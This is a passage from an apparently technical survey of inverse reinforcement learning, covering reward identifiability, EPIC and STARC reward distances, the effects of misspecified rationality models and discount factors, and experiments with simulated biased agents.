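An optimal agent in Y never leaves, whether leaving would lower its total reward by 0.001 or a million, so its behavior doesn't reveal the size of the loss. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the better of two actions 73% of the time when they differ in value by 1, and the investigator can recover that difference from log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The agent's mistakes therefore reveal how much better one action is, provided they follow the assumed formula. If β is unknown, the investigator cannot separate its effect from that of the reward's scale.

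Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for every reward that fits a maximum causal entropy policy. They considered rewards that depend on the state and action. If the policy π gives every action some probability, choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then has π as its policy and v as its values:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

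A grid of 144 cells with four actions has 576 unknown rewards, one for each action in each cell. The policy gives three independent probabilities per cell, or 432 numbers, which leaves 144 unknowns free. These are the values v, one per cell, so behaviour in one environment is not enough to distinguish the reward the agent gets now from the reward it expects later.

The formula also means that every such policy fits some reward perfectly, including the policy of a device that follows a few reflexes. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward α log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the agent takes more often in state s. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the agent has a goal, unless the hypothesis space excludes rewards like this one.

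Requiring the reward to depend only on the state makes the model testable, because many policies then fit no reward. It also removes most of the ambiguity, though some can remain. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring square and the task never ends, the agent alternates between white and black squares whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of each white square and subtracting 1 from that of each black square doesn't change the agent's decisions. If the agent can stay put on even one square, it no longer has to alternate, and the reward is then identifiable up to a constant by Cao and colleagues' condition.

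### When the dynamics change

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that understanding an agent's motives requires knowing its true preferences, though imitating it does not.

In a fixed environment, shaping, scaling and redistribution are harmless because they leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. If the transitions change but the discount does not, shaping and scaling remain harmless for an optimal agent, but redistribution does not. For example, if an engineer rewires the button so that it always opens the left door, the agent that wants the left door keeps pressing the button, while the other agent switches to the certain 0.5.

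Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the transitions change for some state-action pairs, any reward that fits the old behaviour can be replaced by another that fits it equally well and has any chosen expected values for those pairs in the new environment. Any prediction about those pairs must therefore come from the prior or from limits on the hypothesis space.

Even without randomness, the extra ambiguity that optimal behaviour leaves about the reward can make a learned reward fail when circumstances change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. Both rankings send an agent to A. If A becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

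Shaping can also change an agent's behavior when the discount changes, because the added term depends on γ. If the discount in the two-state world rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and both reward tables stay the same, an agent with the income reward still stays in Y. An agent with the bonus reward now loses 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 by staying in Y forever but loses 20 only once by leaving, so it leaves and does not come back.

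### Observing one agent in several environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that they cannot. They consider optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state.

Observing more environments cannot remove *representational unidentifiability*. It arises because changing a reward's scale or adding a constant to it does not affect behaviour in any environment, and because the all-zero reward is consistent with all behaviour. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the environments observed so far do not distinguish two substantively different rewards.

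In one example, an agent takes the shortest route to a square x from everywhere in a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on some of the shortest routes. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. Another maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which limits the relative size of the two rewards.

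If the investigator can choose any transitions, Amin and Singh's algorithm finds the reward in two stages. The investigator first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs run at once. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The investigator adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1%, about 20 environments are enough.

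Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic version on simulated agents in 10×10 mazes, where the investigator could only move walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried left the reward estimate for at least one cell off by more than 5. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and found this effective at identifying the reward.

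Cao and colleagues need fewer environments because they assume a maximum causal entropy agent with known α, whose action probabilities carry more information. Two environments with the same reward but different transitions or discounts are usually enough to identify the reward up to a constant. They are enough if no change in the agent's values could cancel out in both environments at once. The two-state world meets this condition with discounts of 0.9 and 0.99. If the environments barely meet it, small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the inferred reward.

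The investigator also has to know the agents' discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy domain in which two experts had the same reward but different discount factors. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both experts' policies, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

These results are harder to apply to trained networks than to ideal agents. The training discount is on record, but an investigator cannot change it in a finished network, and a second network trained with a different discount may learn a different goal. Changing the environment's transitions is easier, but the proofs assume that the agent behaves as the rationality model predicts in each environment, and a trained network may not do so out of distribution.

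### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

The results above assume the agent knows how its actions work in each environment. Bellot and colleagues drop this assumption for new environments and ask what an observer can still predict. They assume the agent acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of causal equations linking its decisions to their outcomes, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under that model. The model is *grounded*, meaning it gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees those results, including the utility, but not the equations.

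In the medical example, which compares treatments A and B, a second drug holds new patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. In the training data, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Among them, A worked for everyone and B worked for half. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug moved them to that level.

The AI's model could therefore imply that A works for none of that 60% and B for all of them. A would then succeed in 40% of all patients and B in 80%, so A's advantage would be −0.4. At the other extreme, A works for all of the 60% and B for none. A would then succeed in all patients and B in 20%, so A's advantage would be 0.8. Zero lies inside this range, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment as the better one under the AI's model. If more than two thirds of patients had naturally had that blood pressure, with the same success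 rates, A would have the higher overall success rate even in the worst case.

Bellot and colleagues' condition generalises this calculation. With no other information about the patient, an observer can rule out decision d\* when a variable is fixed at z if, and only if, some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_d\*(z) × E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z).

Here P_d(z) is the probability of z in training under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility when z occurred. Utility runs from 0 to 1. The left side of the inequality is the lowest value that any grounded model could give d, and the right side is the highest value that any grounded model could give d\*. When the inequality fails for every d, some grounded model makes d\* the best choice.

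Data from several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI knows that something about a variable has changed and doesn't know how, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out. Small errors in the AI's beliefs have less effect. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions, the worst case for A's advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55.

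The analysis also covers an AI that has learned a goal related to the measured outcome but not identical to it. If the AI's own criterion is also met in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the worst case for A's advantage is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the worst case is −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour provides no information about the AI's choice. Predicting the choices of an agent whose learned goal may differ from its training reward therefore depends on some independent knowledge of how much the two differ.

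### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An investigator comparing an inferred reward with a known one needs a distance measure that ignores differences with no effect on behaviour. Subtracting one reward table from the other would not work, because the income and bonus rewards produce the same behaviour but differ by up to 20.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance, which first removes any potential shaping and then measures correlation. For a reward that depends only on the states before and after a move, the first step is

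C(s,s′) = R(s,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the average reward for moves out of s and M is the average over all moves. In the two-state world, the bonus reward has m(X) = 9.5, m(Y) = −10.5 and M = −0.5. Moving from X to Y therefore gets 19 − 9.45 − 9.5 + 0.45 = 0.5. The table also includes a third reward, *switching*, which gives 1 for every change of state:

| Move | Income, before | Bonus, before | Income and bonus, after | Switching, after |
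|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay in Y | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −20 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two columns. Income and bonus are 0.39 apart before the first step and 0 apart after it. Income and switching have a correlation of 0, so they are 0.71 apart. A reward that favours X as much as income favours Y would be at the maximum distance of 1 from income.

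Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits the *regret*, the return lost by following the best policy for one reward when the other is the true one. The guarantee holds only if the distance is measured on data that covers the transitions those policies make. To show what can happen without that coverage, they built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on those from an expert, but 0.397 on those from a mixture of the two, which reached the spot more often.

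EPIC treats the two button rewards as different, although they lead to the same behaviour with the original button. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also remove redistribution. One of their methods replaces each reward with

C(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where the average is over the next states that actually occur, and V is the value of some fixed policy under R. In the two-state world, with a policy of always staying, income and bonus both become 0 for staying, 10 for moving to Y and −10 for leaving it. The final steps divide each reward by its overall size and take half the distance between the results.

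STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret in the given environment, so a large distance means that optimising the wrong reward can lead to high regret there. But the distances depend on the environment's transitions. The button rewards have a STARC distance of 0 before the rewiring and a positive one after it, so a distance of 0 in the training environment does not guarantee agreement elsewhere. EPIC avoids this dependence by evaluating rewards on transitions that may be impossible in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this feature because a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those it was trained on.

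STARC distances in the middle of the scale are easy to misread. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards with a distance near 0.5 as roughly orthogonal, or unrelated, and note that almost all pairs of rewards are about this far apart. But with the ordinary straight-line distance, exactly orthogonal rewards, such as income and switching, are 0.71 apart. An inferred reward at a distance of 0.7 from the true one may therefore be no better than a guess.

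Gleave and colleagues also used EPIC to score rewards learned by adversarial IRL in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. The policies trained alongside two such rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But the EPIC distances between these rewards and the true one, measured on random movement, were 0.57 and 0.78. New policies trained on them from scratch in the same maze had returns of only −27 and −31.

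## Mathematical results on assuming the wrong rationality model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without an assumed rationality model, even complete knowledge of an agent's policy cannot rule out any reward. They call the model a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The investigator must infer both a planner and a reward from the observed policy, but for any reward, some planner returns that policy.

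### One policy, many goals

Suppose the agent in the seven-cell corridor steps left from every cell until it leaves through exit A. At least four pairs predict this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises its return | 1 for leaving through A |
| Minimises its return | −1 for leaving through A |
| Ignores the reward and steps left | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step left, 0 for each step right |

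Observing the agent more does not help. If the investigator moves exit A and the agent follows it, the policy to explain becomes "go to A wherever it is", and the investigator can rebuild all four pairs around that policy. Amin and Singh's method of changing the environment works only because they assume the agent is optimal.

Preferring the simplest explanation cannot separate a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs in the table add only a few lines to a program for the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. The minimiser and its negated reward add only two minus signs to the pair above them. The argument requires a reasonable programming language,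 since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, the planner-reward pair we would accept as correct is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. The conjecture applies less well to trained agents. If the shortest program for an agent's policy is "run this planner on this reward", then the intended pair is also among the simplest. Choosing the simplest pair then leads to a tie instead of a wrong answer, but the tie still includes a pair with the opposite goal.

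### What breaks the tie

Several proposed fixes change the simplicity measure. One is to count running time as well as program length, which would penalize the planner in the last row because it has to evaluate every action. It would not penalize the planner that ignores reward, which runs as fast as the policy. Another is to limit the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone, but each degenerate pair already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude those pairs, but one could still build others by using one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere. Negating both the planner and the reward would also still leave their complexities almost unchanged.

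Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the investigator needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply. The standard methods already make some, such as assuming that β is positive, so that the agent picks better actions more often than worse ones. In the corridor, after two steps left, the probability that the agent's goal was exit A was 0.95 at β = 10. If β = 10 and β = −10 are equally likely beforehand, that probability falls to 0.51, because an agent that reliably avoids B moves much like one that reliably seeks A. Limiting the reward hypothesis space is another normative assumption. A space that contains only rewards for reaching an exit excludes the possibility that the agent likes stepping left.

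An investigator can also look inside the agent for evidence of its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and judge from his confidence that she will lose. She calls in both cases, but the program that produces the call differs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This evidence is useful only if the investigator knows what the program's variables stand for, and a neural network's weights can be read but are not labelled.

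Knowledge of the training process can supply some of the missing assumptions. If the agent's return rose during training, that is a good reason to describe the network as a maximiser in the situations that training covered, but a weaker reason to do so elsewhere. The maze agent that still goes to the top right corner after the cross has moved may be a competent planner whose goal is the corner or a poor planner whose goal is the cross, and the training record fits both descriptions. Choosing between them by taking the training reward to be the goal would assume what the inference is meant to find.

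### Which wrong models are harmless

In practice investigators do assume a rationality model, so the useful question is how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. An agent with reward R follows the policy g(R), where g is its actual rule. The investigator assumes a different rule f, and infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R). The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if

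1. every such R_H is equivalent to R,
2. every inferred reward would also be equivalent to the true one if the agent did follow f,
3. f can produce every policy that g produces, and
4. f and g are different.

Two rewards can be equivalent in two senses. In the weaker sense, they have the same optimal policies. In the stronger sense, they rank all policies in the same order.

For example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three levers worth 1, 0.9 and 0. It is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so it pulls the best lever 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An investigator who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 concludes that the best lever is worth log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 more than either of the others. The inferred reward passes the weaker test because it ranks the right lever first. It fails the stronger test because it gives the levers worth 0.9 and 0 the same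 value.

Skalse and Abate proved that this holds generally. The Boltzmann-rational model passes the weaker test whenever the agent's actual rule gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest probability. It passes because the most frequent action is the best one under all these rules, as the model assumes. The only error the model can have and still pass the stronger test is a wrong value of β, which only rescales the inferred reward.

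The optimality model fails the stronger test even when it is correct, because rewards with the same best policies can rank the other policies differently. Under the weaker test, it tolerates no error about which actions the agent's rule produces. Each set of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent rewards, so if the agent's actual rule ever produces a different set, the investigator infers a reward from the wrong class. The Boltzmann-rational model does tolerate some error, because many different action probabilities lead to the same class.

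Under the stronger test, the maximum causal entropy model tolerates a wrong value of its weight α but no other error. An investigator who confuses this model with the Boltzmann-rational model can fail even the weaker test. At α = 1, the causal entropy agent next to exit A turned back about 98% of the time, although A was its goal. An investigator using the Boltzmann formula would infer that turning back was the agent's best action.

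### Measuring the size of the error

Both tests only give a yes or no. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper on sensitivity to misspecification replaces "equivalent" with "at a STARC distance of at most ε", a distance based on how two rewards rank policies. With this change, the Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models tolerate an actual rule g if, and only if,

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R, where t(R) is at most ε away from R.

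In other words, the agent must behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for some reward close to its real one. Not counting shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, t can change the reward by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times its size when ε is below 0.5. That size is measured after removing shaping and redistribution. An ε of 0.1 allows a change of about 20%. This formula is from Skalse and Abate's longer paper, published later in 2024. The earlier version has ε/2 in place of ε, which omits the factor of one half in the definition of the distance.

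The 2023 paper sounds reassuring and the 2024 paper alarming largely because they define error differently. In the lever example, the weaker 2023 test finds no error because the inferred reward identifies the best lever correctly. The STARC distance also depends on how the reward ranks inferior choices, so it puts the true and inferred rewards 0.46 apart, compared with 0.71 for unrelated rewards. Which measure matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. It correctly predicts the agent's favourite lever, but if someone removes that lever, it does not show that the agent strongly prefers one of the remaining two.

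The 2024 paper also analyzes the case where the agent's policy always stays within a small distance δ of the model's prediction. A model is robust to such *perturbations* exactly when rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models, meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is.

The proof uses agents that are nearly indifferent between their options. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that values one lever 0.001 more than another pulls it 50.025% of the time. An agent with the reverse preference pulls it 49.975% of the time. Their goals are opposite, at the maximum distance of 1, but an error of 0.05 percentage points in the measured policy would be enough to mistake one agent for the other.

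Such agents may be rare, and for the Boltzmann-rational model one can exclude them by fixing the size of rewards after removing shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate show that requiring a minimum size fails if size includes shaping, because adding a large potential makes any reward big without changing behaviour. Once shaping and redistribution are removed and the size is fixed, rewards that are far apart always produce measurably different policies, although how different depends on the environment. An agent that strongly prefers some actions is therefore much less exposed to this problem than the theorem suggests.

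Two models can also make similar predictions but attribute very different goals to a person. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors in how the task leads to it could predict fewer days correctly, and choosing the more accurate model would then give the wrong goal.

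### A wrong discount factor

The 2023 paper proved that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor under either test. It suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward. But the 2024 paper proved that the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, however close the assumed discount factor is to the agent's own. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

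The 2024 paper explains the result with three states. From the start, an agent can go directly to the end or take a detour through a middle state. Suppose its discount is 0.90, its β is 10, and it gets 1 for the direct move, nothing for the first leg of the detour and 1 for the second. The detour is worth 0.90 and the direct move 1, so the agent goes directly with probability 0.73. An investigator who knows β infers correctly that the direct move is better by 0.10, but assumes a discount of 0.91 when working out the rewards. Both inferred rewards below fit the behaviour perfectly under that assumption:

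| | Start to middle | Middle to end | Start to end | Detour minus direct, discount 0.91 | Detour minus direct, discount 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Small inferred reward | 0 | 1 | 1.01 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Large inferred reward | 18.2 | −19 | 1.01 | −0.10 | +0.09 |

The large reward differs from the small one by potential shaping, with a potential of 20 in the middle state. The shaping cancels at a discount of 0.91 but not at 0.90, where it makes the detour look better. Because there is only one decision to make, preferring the detour amounts to having the opposite goal, at a distance of 1.

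The potential has to exceed 11 to reverse the preference here. If the investigator had assumed a discount of 0.901, the potential would have to exceed 101. A smaller mistake about the discount therefore does harm only if the hypothesis space allows larger rewards. With a Laplacian prior of scale 1 on each of the three rewards, the posterior probability that the detour is better at a discount of 0.90 is about 2 in 100 million.

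Skalse and Abate argue that an algorithm's preference for some rewards over others makes little difference to their results. However, their definition also requires the inferred reward to be accurate when the assumed discount is correct. If the correct discount is 0.91 but the rewards are still compared at 0.90, no prior can guarantee accuracy, because the data do not show how the agent would act with a different discount. Describing an agent only at the discount it actually uses is easier, and a sensible prior helps.

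The agent may also not discount exponentially. *Hyperbolic* discounting shrinks rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, which can make an agent keep postponing work it cares about. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inference about a person who has nine days to complete a tedious task and waits until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only random errors assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished it, the model treated all of the person's behavior as noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

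In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the behaviour of an agent with non-exponential discounting generally reveals too little about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the form of discounting is known.

Mistakes about the transitions have a similar effect. Suppose a rightward move on a slippery floor takes the agent straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first reward function gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1. Such mistakes are less of a concern for agents in simulation, where the investigator knows the transitions. Knowing the discount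 used in training helps less, because a network that only approximates the optimal policy may not act like an ideal agent with that discount.

### From small tables to trained networks

The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the investigator knows the policy in every state. A network that plays a game from images encounters only a fraction of the possible states, so an investigator has to estimate much of its policy or leave it unexamined. The theorems also compare the inferred reward with the agent's true reward, but an agent that follows a few reflexes may not have one.

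Most of the negative results allow the reward for every transition to be any number. Inference over a short list of goals is much less sensitive to a wrong rationality model. After the agent takes two steps left in the corridor with two possible exits, assuming a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9 lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.60, but A remains the more likely goal. In a more extreme case from the 2023 paper, only one transition has any reward, and a wrong discount does no harm because the discount no longer affects which policies are best. Restrictions like these help only if the hypothesis space still includes the agent's real goal.

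Finally, the definitions are worst-case, so a single badly inferred reward makes a model fail, even if it would work for almost every trained agent. Skalse and Abate describe a weaker, probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with 95% probability, and the algorithm returns a reward from that set whenever one fits. If the model is robust on that set, the error is at most ε with at least 95% probability. To use this result, an investigator would need to know which rewards trained agents tend to have.

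## Simulated agents with a planted reward and a planted bias

Simulations can measure how much error a wrong rationality model causes in a typical case, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems cover the worst case. A researcher writes a planner with a known bias, gives it a known reward, runs IRL on its behaviour and compares the inferred reward with the planted one.

These planners stood in for people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain why they did not use real subjects. Researchers cannot choose a person's biases, and to infer a person's true reward from behaviour or reports, they must assume which biases affected that person, which is the assumption being tested. A program avoids both problems. Like a trained network, it is an artificial agent, but nobody specifies a trained network's biases in advance.

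### Biases that make a reward easier to infer

Chan and colleagues began with the equation a rational planner uses to compute the value of each state, and changed one part at a time. This gave them eight biases:

| Part of the equation | Bias | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann-rationality | Sometimes takes worse actions |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Misjudges how random the environment is |
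| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Shrinks large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal | Cares about the largest single reward, not the total |
| Discounting | Low discount factor | Undervalues later rewards |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores rewards more than h moves away |
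| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discounts steeply at first, then gently |

The first experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The investigator knew the agent's bias and its exact strength, and computed the full posterior over these candidates.

With 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the posterior probability of the true reward was higher than for a rational agent. Prospect bias was the exception, and optimism did best. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

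In a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, an agent's bias can make its rewards easier to infer. Two cells contain rewards worth between 0 and 4, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. A rational agent detours around the hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or 0, so an observer can't tell these two values apart from its route. An agent that plans only five moves ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can tell them apart.

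Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car merges between two others. The investigator had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. The true weight's posterior probability (a geometric average) was about 0.50 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.44 at five steps, and 0.25 at seven, which is no better than guessing. Drivers with the shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if their weight on speed was high enough, while those with the longest horizon merged in much the same way whatever the weight.

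By this measure, a well-trained agent may be a poor subject for IRL because it behaves more like the rational planner. But a bias helps an investigator infer the reward only if the investigator knows about the bias.

### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

When Chan and colleagues instead assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, inference could give worse results than keeping the prior. This wrong assumption affected the results far more than the type of bias did.

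In a version of the corridor, watching the agent makes the investigator's inference worse. The agent starts in cell 3, two moves from exit A and four from exit B. A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, but the agent ignores anything more than three moves away, so it leaves through A. The investigator considers two candidates, the true reward and one with the values swapped, and assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 and a discount of 0.9. Under the true reward, such an agent would step left from cell 3 with probability 0.004 and again from cell 2 with probability 0.00000009. The posterior for the true reward therefore falls from 0.5 to about 3 in 10 billion. An investigator who knew about the short horizon would have left it at 0.5, because this agent leaves through A under either reward.

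The model of the bias does not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or confusing the two kinds of short-sightedness (a low discount factor and a short horizon), still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

Another option is to leave the bias unspecified. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps the set of all rewards under which the agent's return is within a stated amount ε of the best possible. In the corridor, the agent earns 0.9 by leaving through A when it could have earned 2.92 at B, so the true reward stays in the set if ε is at least 2.02. The swapped reward stays in the set too. This method avoids confidently inferring the wrong reward, but to choose ε, the investigator has to know how far the agent might fall short on a goal that is still unknown.

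### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the inferred reward must improve as the rationality model improves. They described a reward by its parameters θ and inferred the θ that made the observed behaviour most likely. They measured the rationality model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's actual probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the agent's actions. It is zero when the two probabilities always agree.

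The first result is that a small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is an agent that differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared distance between this agent's true θ and the inferred θ is nevertheless more than half of the largest possible.

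The proof constructs this agent by adding a narrow spike of probability at each recorded action. In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. Agents prefer low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The only recorded action is 1, so the investigator infers that θ is near 1. But the agent has θ near 0 and a spike at exactly 1. A spike this narrow contains very little probability, so the agent would almost never produce the record that misleads the investigator. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

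Their second result limits the error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The divergence here is measured at the true reward and averaged over the states the agent visits. The result requires the data to single out one reward and the policies to be *strongly log-concave*, meaning that the log probability of every action, plotted against θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it therefore keeps becoming less likely.

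With unlimited data, the limit follows from comparing the assumed model's fit at the true reward with its fit at the inferred reward, where fit means the average log probability the model gives to the agent's actions. At the true reward, the model's fit is worse than a perfect model's by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred reward gives the model its best fit, which is no better than a perfect model's, so the fit at the true reward is worse than this best fit by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, if the true reward is at distance d from the inferred one, its fit is also worse by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 cannot exceed the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues state the curvature condition for both the agent and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model, which an investigator can inspect.

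The usefulness of the limit depends on c, and the guarantee is weak for agents that rarely make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 describes a choice between a lever worth θ and a lever worth nothing, and the KL divergence is 0.01. If θ is known to lie between 0 and 3, the error is at most about 0.67. If θ could be as high as 5, the limit rises to 1.7. At θ = 5 the model picks the better lever 99.3% of the time, and choices that consistent give little information about how much better that lever is.

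Simple environments can also violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so seeing the agent go up supports two separate ranges of θ.

They also derived limits on the KL divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is proportional to the error, but the multiplier can be very large. In the grid worlds they tested, using a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.98 gives a limit of at least 500, although θ only ranged from 1 to 4. That limit is too loose to be useful, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

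*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for planning in new environments. If an agent acts in every environment exactly as the assumed maximum causal entropy model predicts for some reward close to its real one, the only return lost to the mismatch is what the agent itself loses by acting on the nearby reward.

### Tests with grid worlds, landers and people

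Hong and colleagues' grid worlds had 8×4 cells, with a goal worth θ = 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. One set of agents underestimated this risk and so headed for the goal too readily. Another had too low a discount factor and preferred the waypoint. The investigator assumed neither bias and chose among 64 values of θ. In all three layouts, the error in θ rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences gave small errors.

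The next agents were trained networks. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The investigator inferred the pad's horizontal position, θ, from 10,000 recorded actions. The assumed model was a near-optimal network that Hong and colleagues had trained for 600 episodes. Some of the observed agents had learned with the wrong engine power and fell short of the pad. Others had stopped training early. Again, the error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

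To test with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the researchers moved the assumed model in steps from the near-optimal network towards the one that imitated the players.

These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems partly because only one number was unknown, which rules out the potential shaping that made a slightly wrong discount so harmful. Of these tests, the early-stopped landers are the closest to the problem of inferring a trained agent's goal, and they show that an unfinished policy need not ruin the inference when the list of possible goals is this simple.

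### Learning the bias from examples

An investigator could also try to learn the rationality model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the step-by-step calculation of state values. They trained it to predict an agent's policy from a maze and a reward. To infer an unknown reward, they then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

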